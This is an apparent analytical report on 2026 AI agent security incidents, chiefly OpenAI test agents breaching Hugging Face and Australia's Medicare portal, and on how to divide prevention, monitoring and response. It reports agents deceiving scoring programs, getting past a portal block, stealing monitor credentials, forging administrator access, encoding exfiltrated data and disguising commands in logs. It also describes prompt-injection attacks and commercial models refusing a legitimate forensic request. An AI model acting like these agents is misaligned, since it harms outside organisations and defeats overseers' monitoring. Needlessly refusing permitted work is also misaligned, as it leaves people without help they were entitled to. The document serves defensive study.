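On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure led to an investigation. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server.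 The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

The times in OpenAI's report show where the delays were:

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First message to other agents, 12 May | Monitoring alert, 27 June | 46 days |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | Package service goes offline for repair, 5 July | 8 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert that led to a halt, 19 July | 11 days |
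| That alert, 12:03 UTC | Responders start stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face server reveals credentials, 11 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, 20 July | 9 days |

The response on 19 July was quick compared with the other steps, but in those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, and took control of the machine that ran the package service. One agent completed its assigned challenge three minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

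The alert on 27 June is the most instructive because the test continued even after the tool had detected suspicious activity and responders had traced it to its source. A more accurate detector would not have changed the decision to continue.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under this rule, the test would probably have stopped on 27 June, because the alert was real. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

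OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often stated in their reasoning that they meant to deceive the scoring program. But OpenAI was assessing its own monitor, and it already knew what to look for. The report does not give the number of false alarms the monitor would have raised over the same weeks. Under a rule that pauses work after 30 minutes of doubt, that number would determine how often legitimate research stops.

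### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine using sources that included a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated system that researchers use for aggregated data. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and accessed non-public files.

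*Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal's access controls had failed and that the government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it in August during a review of past model activity that it had begun after the Hugging Face breach. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox for such disclosures. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

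The harm appears to have been small, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The government set up a task force, began a forensic investigation and asked for the data to move to a better-protected platform. The response was slow, and the harm was limited only by what the portal contained. If it had held patient records, nobody could have warned the patients for nearly three months.

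OpenAI was much quicker to disclose the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's report, it found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and published the news on 21 July. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July and was investigating it. The Medicare breach, which the Australian government had not noticed, took 98 days to become public.

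### What a response consists of

An agent is harder to stop when many copies are running. OpenAI started stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. It is now building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

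Credentials that an agent has copied still work after the agent is stopped, so responders also have to revoke them. Some credentials can be used to make others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking each new credential would have achieved little while the key still worked. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the attack had affected and began replacing others as a precaution.

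Responders next undo the agent's actions. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI and Hugging Face also rebuilt compromised machines, because removing the known changes may leave others in place. Hugging Face checked that its published software still matched the expected versions, because a tampered package could have carried the attack to its users. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes.

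Some actions can't be undone. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test's challenges and solutions. Nobody can make those datasets or the four code repositories secret again. Replacing a stolen password, by contrast, makes the stolen copy useless. Similarly, the email assistant's user can change a leaked security code but can't take back a medical letter sent to a stranger. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but only if somebody notices in time.

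Responders have to reconstruct events from logs to find out what to revoke or undo. Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had safeguards that blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. It recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

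Even a complete log can be hard to read. The agents had encoded much of the data they moved, and noze reports that a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Analysts recovered the rest after working out the encoding.

A log can also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had successfully disguised the command it was running. All of these cases were small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors and scoring programs ultimately use. These findings could both be correct if the monitors rely on separate records. Responders should have at least one record that the agent can't write to, so that it can't falsify it.

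Responders also have to notify the people affected, who may be able to limit the damage themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days after cutting off access, before it knew who was responsible, and advised users to replace their access tokens. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had also gone to the police. Notification helped the investigation too, since the companies linked the breach to OpenAI's models only when they compared their findings.

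A full explanation takes longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower investigations to provide the basic facts sooner.

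### Incidents missing from the record

These cases are a poor guide to how quickly companies usually notice an incident, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices and discloses it. OpenAI might never have discovered the Medicare breach if a different breach had not prompted it to search its records. Incidents that nobody notices have no detection time, so leaving them out makes detection look faster than it is.

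Public cases include too few quick successes as well as too few complete failures. If a monitor stops the email assistant from sending a security code to a stranger, neither the company nor journalists have much reason to report it. The two omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which matters more.

The sample is also narrow. Both well-documented breaches came from OpenAI's internal tests, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to Jose and Thomas. These are large developers with the staff and computing power to search their past records. OpenAI examined millions of model runs after the Hugging Face breach. A small company that uses an email assistant may keep few logs and have nobody to read them.

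Outside investigators depend on the developer's cooperation. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the public account of OpenAI's delays comes mostly from OpenAI.

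### Repair at the developer

After an incident, someone has to repair the weakness that allowed it. The flaws in the package service were ordinary software flaws, and OpenAI reported them to the service's maker. If an agent follows planted text, however, the weakness is partly in the model, which usually only its developer can retrain.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. The cycle has four steps:

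1. An automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, writes a planted text and tries it in a simulator. The simulator returns the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker uses them to improve the text. It repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
2. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent's model to resist it, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed.
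3. Engineers study the successful attacks and adjust other safeguards, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's input.
4. OpenAI releases the new model to all Atlas users, and the attacker starts looking for weaknesses again.

In one attack that this process found, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads a planted email in the inbox and instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. Retraining could stop the agent from doing this again, but it would not have recalled the letter if the attack had happened to a real user.

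The cycle has advantages. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't, and it keeps generating new attacks against the current model instead of replaying old ones. A repaired model can also reach every user without each company repairing its own agent. But the training can only respond to known weaknesses, and a human attacker may try something the automated one never does.

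OpenAI's post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so it does not show how much the repair helped. It also omits how long OpenAI took to release the fix after discovering the attack, and has no figures on whether the retrained agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. OpenAI says it is finding new attack strategies before they appear in the wild, but it can check this only against real attacks that someone has noticed.

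The company does not expect this process to end. It writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". To limit what a successful attack can do, it advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task allows, read confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Asking an assistant to answer anything urgent is almost as broad.

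## How should prevention, monitoring and response be divided?

OpenAI expects to keep repairing its models against prompt injection indefinitely, so a company that runs an email assistant has to decide what the assistant may do while those repairs continue. Almost everyone recommends combining prevention with monitoring, but they disagree about whether a defence that usually works justifies giving an agent a dangerous permission.

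### Layers or guarantees first

The UK's NCSC doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection completely, so it advises companies to reduce the risk and limit the damage. The attacks described in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) support this view. The most effective ones now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people. One from 2025 looked like a routine work email about a restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says filters on incoming text don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

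OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps the refunds with ordinary software. In the same way, OpenAI wants to limit what a deceived agent can do.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. A deterministic control, such as a sandbox or a limit on tools, applies a fixed rule that no text can override. A probabilistic control, such as a detector, only lowers the attacker's success rate. The Forum recommends using both, because deterministic controls alone may reduce an agent's usefulness too much.

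Willison objects that a filter that usually works does not provide security, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues support his view, at least for the defences of 2025. CaMeL is also designed on the assumption that attackers can fool the model, so its guarantee comes from the software around the model. The Computing Community Consortium, a group of US computing researchers, has urged the government to give industry incentives to build in security from the start instead of adding it after deployment.

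The two camps agree on more than this suggests. The Forum's brief warns against relying on detection alone and recommends both CaMeL and Willison's rule against combining private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reviews comments sent in March to NIST, the US standards agency. The most frequent requests included a deterministic layer that enforces policy, least privilege, runtime monitoring with a way to undo actions, and human oversight that increases with risk. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, also found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

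People still disagree about how to handle tasks that no guarantee covers. For example, an assistant that answers strangers has to write to people the user has never approved, using text those strangers supplied. Those who favour layers would allow this with a detector and perhaps a confirmation step, while those who want guarantees first would narrow the assistant's job or have a person send the replies. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that access control leaves a risk that only oversight at run time can address. That is true of the contents of replies to permitted recipients. But a monitor only reduces this risk, and nobody can say by how much against a skilled attacker.

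Both positions are reasonable for different kinds of harm. If a single successful attack would cause intolerable, irreversible harm, engineers should set the agent's permissions as if there were no detector, then add one anyway. If the harm is reversible, a detector that usually works is a good reason to give the agent broader permissions.

### What the guidance of 2026 asks for

Several government agencies issued advice on agents in 2026. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with security agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. The table compares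 these documents with the two from industry.

| Guidance | Main audience | Before the agent runs | While it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Developers who connect a model to an application | The limits a person in the same job would have | Confirm or block when private data would leave |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Low-risk tasks only, least privilege, a separate identity for each agent | Continuous monitoring, human approval of high-impact actions |
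| Frontier Model Forum, June | Developers, deployers and users | Sandboxes, narrow tool access, tests of outside tools | Detectors, logs, confirmation of high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| NIST and partners, October | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Technical controls, trained responders | Tested and protected monitors, evidence, shutdown, notification |

The Five Eyes agencies are the strictest, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. An assistant with full access to a private inbox hardly meets that standard, however closely it is monitored. The Forum would instead restrict what the assistant can do, for example by letting it process only mail from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients. Either restriction would stop a stranger's email from making the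 assistant send that stranger a security code, but would also remove some of what people want the assistant for.

Of the four, only OpenAI's guidance describes a particular product's defence in any detail. To do harm, an attacker needs a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism is meant to control such actions. It tries to detect when a web request would pass something from the conversation to a third party, and then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses, but it gives no figures for either defence.

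NIST's practices cover the whole course of an incident, including a check that containment works before agents resume. That check would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when an agent regained internet access within a day of tests restarting. But the practices are mainly about agents that go wrong by themselves. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the central term, "control incident", excludes actions directed by an adversary, including through prompt injection. If the assistant mailed out the security code because of a planted message, that would not count as a control incident, although older cybersecurity guidance would still apply. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the document for leaving organisations exposed when agents attack them.

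Other NIST work is more directly relevant to attacks. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises ten design principles from late October. Under them, each agent would have its own identity and minimal, temporary, revocable access, and its actions would be recorded in a log it can't alter. An assistant that signs in with its user's password has no identity of its own, so investigators may be unable to tell its emails from the user's. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. Its taxonomy of attacks on agents is also still a draft, released for comment in November (NIST, 2026).

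None of this guidance is binding. NIST calls its practices voluntary, and the Five Eyes document includes a disclaimer that its advice is general. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* discusses an exception, the EU's AI Act, which introduces a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they reach the market. An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. The same article cites a NIST report from March that identified no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in use, so a provider can have a duty to monitor without an accepted way to test whether its monitoring works.

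### Dividing actions by whether somebody can undo them

The Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible steps. Put together, their advice suggests a simple division:

- If an action could do serious harm that nobody can undo, software must block it or a person must decide before it happens.
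- If somebody can undo the action, the agent may go ahead, and the company relies on detecting mistakes and reversing them.
- If little is at stake either way, a log is enough.

The second case depends on time. Undoing an action works only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{undo}},$$

where $t_{\text{undo}}$ is how long reversal stays possible. A mail system that keeps deleted messages for 30 days gives the company 30 days to notice. That is ample for a monitor that reports every hour, but it would not have been enough for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took more than a month to discover. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a related worry from a NIST workshop, that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Where the time is short, software has to do the first part of the response, for instance by pausing the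 agent.

Engineers can often move an action from one class to another. If the mail system holds each outgoing message for ten minutes, sending is reversible during that time. ADR's check would fit into those ten minutes, but its hourly log collection would not.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on someone else's system. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant asked to book gym classes. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The user hadn't approved this, and no attacker was involved. An engineer who assumed that bookings can always be cancelled would have wrongly classified the action as reversible.

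The Five Eyes agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise planted text could lead the agent to treat a risky action as routine. An attacker may also split one serious action into many small ones, such as deleting 2,000 messages one at a time, so it helps to limit the total. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes a "risk budget", which caps the exposure an agent can build up over a long task.

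### Applying the rule to the email assistant

| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Control beforehand | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a message | No, but it changes little by itself | Limit folders, hide security codes | Log of what the assistant read |
| Drafting a reply | Yes, until it goes out | None | Scan before sending |
| Sending to someone the user named | No | Check the recipient and scan the contents | Log |
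| Sending to anyone else | No | The user approves the recipient and text, or software blocks the message | Log |
| Moving mail to the bin | Yes, until the bin empties | Cap on the number per session | Alert on unusual numbers, restore |
| Deleting permanently | No | Remove the permission | None |

Reading email exposes the model to hostile text and private data, even though it leaves the mailbox unchanged. Logging what the assistant reads is enough only if its later steps are controlled. Some data is so valuable and so easy to recognise that the assistant should not see it at all. Uber's check for passwords and keys shows that simple software can find such strings with few mistakes, and a similar check could remove most security codes from messages before the model reads them.

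Drafting is the safest useful task the assistant performs. If the user asks it to answer anything urgent, it can draft replies and leave them for her to send. An attacker can still influence a draft, and a user in a hurry may send it without noticing, so a scan just before sending is worthwhile even when a person sends the message.

Sending messages needs the strictest control, and so do opening web addresses and running searches, since either can also leak data. The rule is looser for recipients the user has named, because an attacker can't use a planted message to join that list. The assistant could still tell an approved colleague something she shouldn't know, so the table adds a scan of the message's contents.

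A small design change can remove the need for some approval requests. If the assistant can move mail to the bin but not empty it, it can tidy an inbox without asking for approval. The assistant's logs are an exception. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a person review any request to delete them, since an attacker would want to remove them first.

### How well people review approval requests

This division leaves the hardest cases to people, and there is little evidence on how well people handle them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions but give no figures on how often reviewers spot a bad one. The Forum acknowledges that some users may ignore approval requests or click through them, which would create "the illusion of oversight". It lists the effect of user fatigue as a question for further research.

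The available evidence comes from similar situations. An approval request for a harmless email is much like a false alarm, so Axelsson's warning that people stop trusting unreliable alarms probably applies here. OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the 27 June alert even though they were specialists with time to investigate, and a user with a queue of emails has neither advantage. But we can't estimate how often reviewers fail from one misjudged alert.

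The number of approval requests probably matters a good deal. At the counts Kolluri and colleagues measured, a reviewer with ten minutes per agent could spend about 12 seconds on each request from the ordinary agent and 35 seconds on each from Prudentia. If a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and each needs one ten-second approval, its employees spend almost 28 hours a day on approvals.

The content of the request also matters. If it only asks whether to allow the sending tool, the user has no basis for a decision. Safe Url's confirmation shows the information that would be sent, so a user who sees her own security code next to a stranger's address has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. The design is plausible, but OpenAI reports no test of how users respond to it.

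User approval helps most when the user has information the agent lacks. She can recognize a message forged in her name, but she may know no more than the agent about whether a supplier's invoice is genuine.

### Two layers in numbers

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on the assistant. Preventive controls stop 99% of them, which leaves ten. A monitor then catches 67% of those, the rate ADR achieved on its makers' benchmark:

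$$1{,}000 \times (1-0.99) \times (1-0.67) = 3.3$$

About three attacks succeed, assuming the monitor catches 67% of those that got past the first layer. If those attacks also tend to fool the monitor and it catches only 20% of them, eight succeed. To find out which case applies, a company would have to test its monitor on attacks that got past its other defences, because a rate measured on attacks in general may be much too high.

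Adding a second layer of defense may not be enough. Nasr and colleagues' best combination of a trained model and a filter still failed in 64% of scenarios.

Removing the sending tool prevents all 1,000 attempts from doing harm through it, however the attacks are worded and however similar the weaknesses of the model and monitor are. The agent can then no longer do any task that needs the tool, so the user has to send each reply herself. Other ways to send data out, such as web requests, also remain open until engineers close them.

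Response improves the figures in a way that the multiplication leaves out. Suppose one attacker makes all the attempts, and responders shut that attacker out as soon as the monitor catches anything. If the monitor catches each surviving attack with probability $c$, independently of the others, the $k$-th survivor does harm only if the monitor has missed it and all those before it. The expected number of successful attacks among ten survivors is then

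$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} (1-c)^k.$$

For $c = 0.67$ this is about 0.5 instead of 3.3, and for $c = 0.2$ it is about 3.6 instead of 8. Even a weak monitor more than halves the harm if somebody acts on its first correct alert. The gain disappears if nobody reads the alert until morning, if responders mistake it for another false alarm, or if the attacker switches to a new address.

Preventive controls can warn responders even earlier. When a rule blocks the assistant from writing to an unapproved address, software can report the blocked attempt, and responders learn of the attack before anything has got out. The Foundation for American Innovation wants a standard format for reporting near misses, including blocked attempts and contained injections, so that organisations can learn from them as well as from successful attacks. Some blocked attempts will be ordinary mistakes by the model, so the reports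 still need sorting.

### What monitoring itself costs

A monitor has to read the assistant's emails to judge them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, which for this assistant means copying much of the mailbox into a log. The people who sent the emails never agreed to that, and the log is itself a target for theft. A company can instead record only the recipients, times and tools used, but then the monitor can't assess what a reply says, and responders would struggle to work out what leaked. The Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as one of the field's open problems.

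Delay depends on how many actions have to wait for the monitor's check. In a task of average length for ADR-Bench, a two-second check before each tool call would add almost a minute. If the monitor checks only sending in advance and everything else afterwards, a task with one outgoing email takes two seconds longer. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore reduces delay as well as the number of approvals.

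Staff spend most of their time on false alarms, but the logs are also a burden. According to the Five Eyes agencies, an agent's long reasoning and large context produce very large logs, much of them repetitive or irrelevant to oversight, and useful signals are hard to extract. Shorter logs take less space to store and less time to search, but nobody knows in advance which details an investigation will need.

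The monitor is also a new target. It often has access to more data than the agent, and it may be able to stop the agent or revoke the agent's credentials. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. One of NIST's ten practices is to validate and secure the monitors. The Five Eyes agencies recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs and using several independent monitors to check the agents' reports against those logs.

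An attacker can misuse a monitor without breaking into it. If the assistant stops whenever a detector flags a message, anyone who can email it can stop it by sending something that looks suspicious. The company could instead set the flagged message aside, let the assistant continue with the rest, and stop it completely only when there are signs that it has begun to act on an attack.
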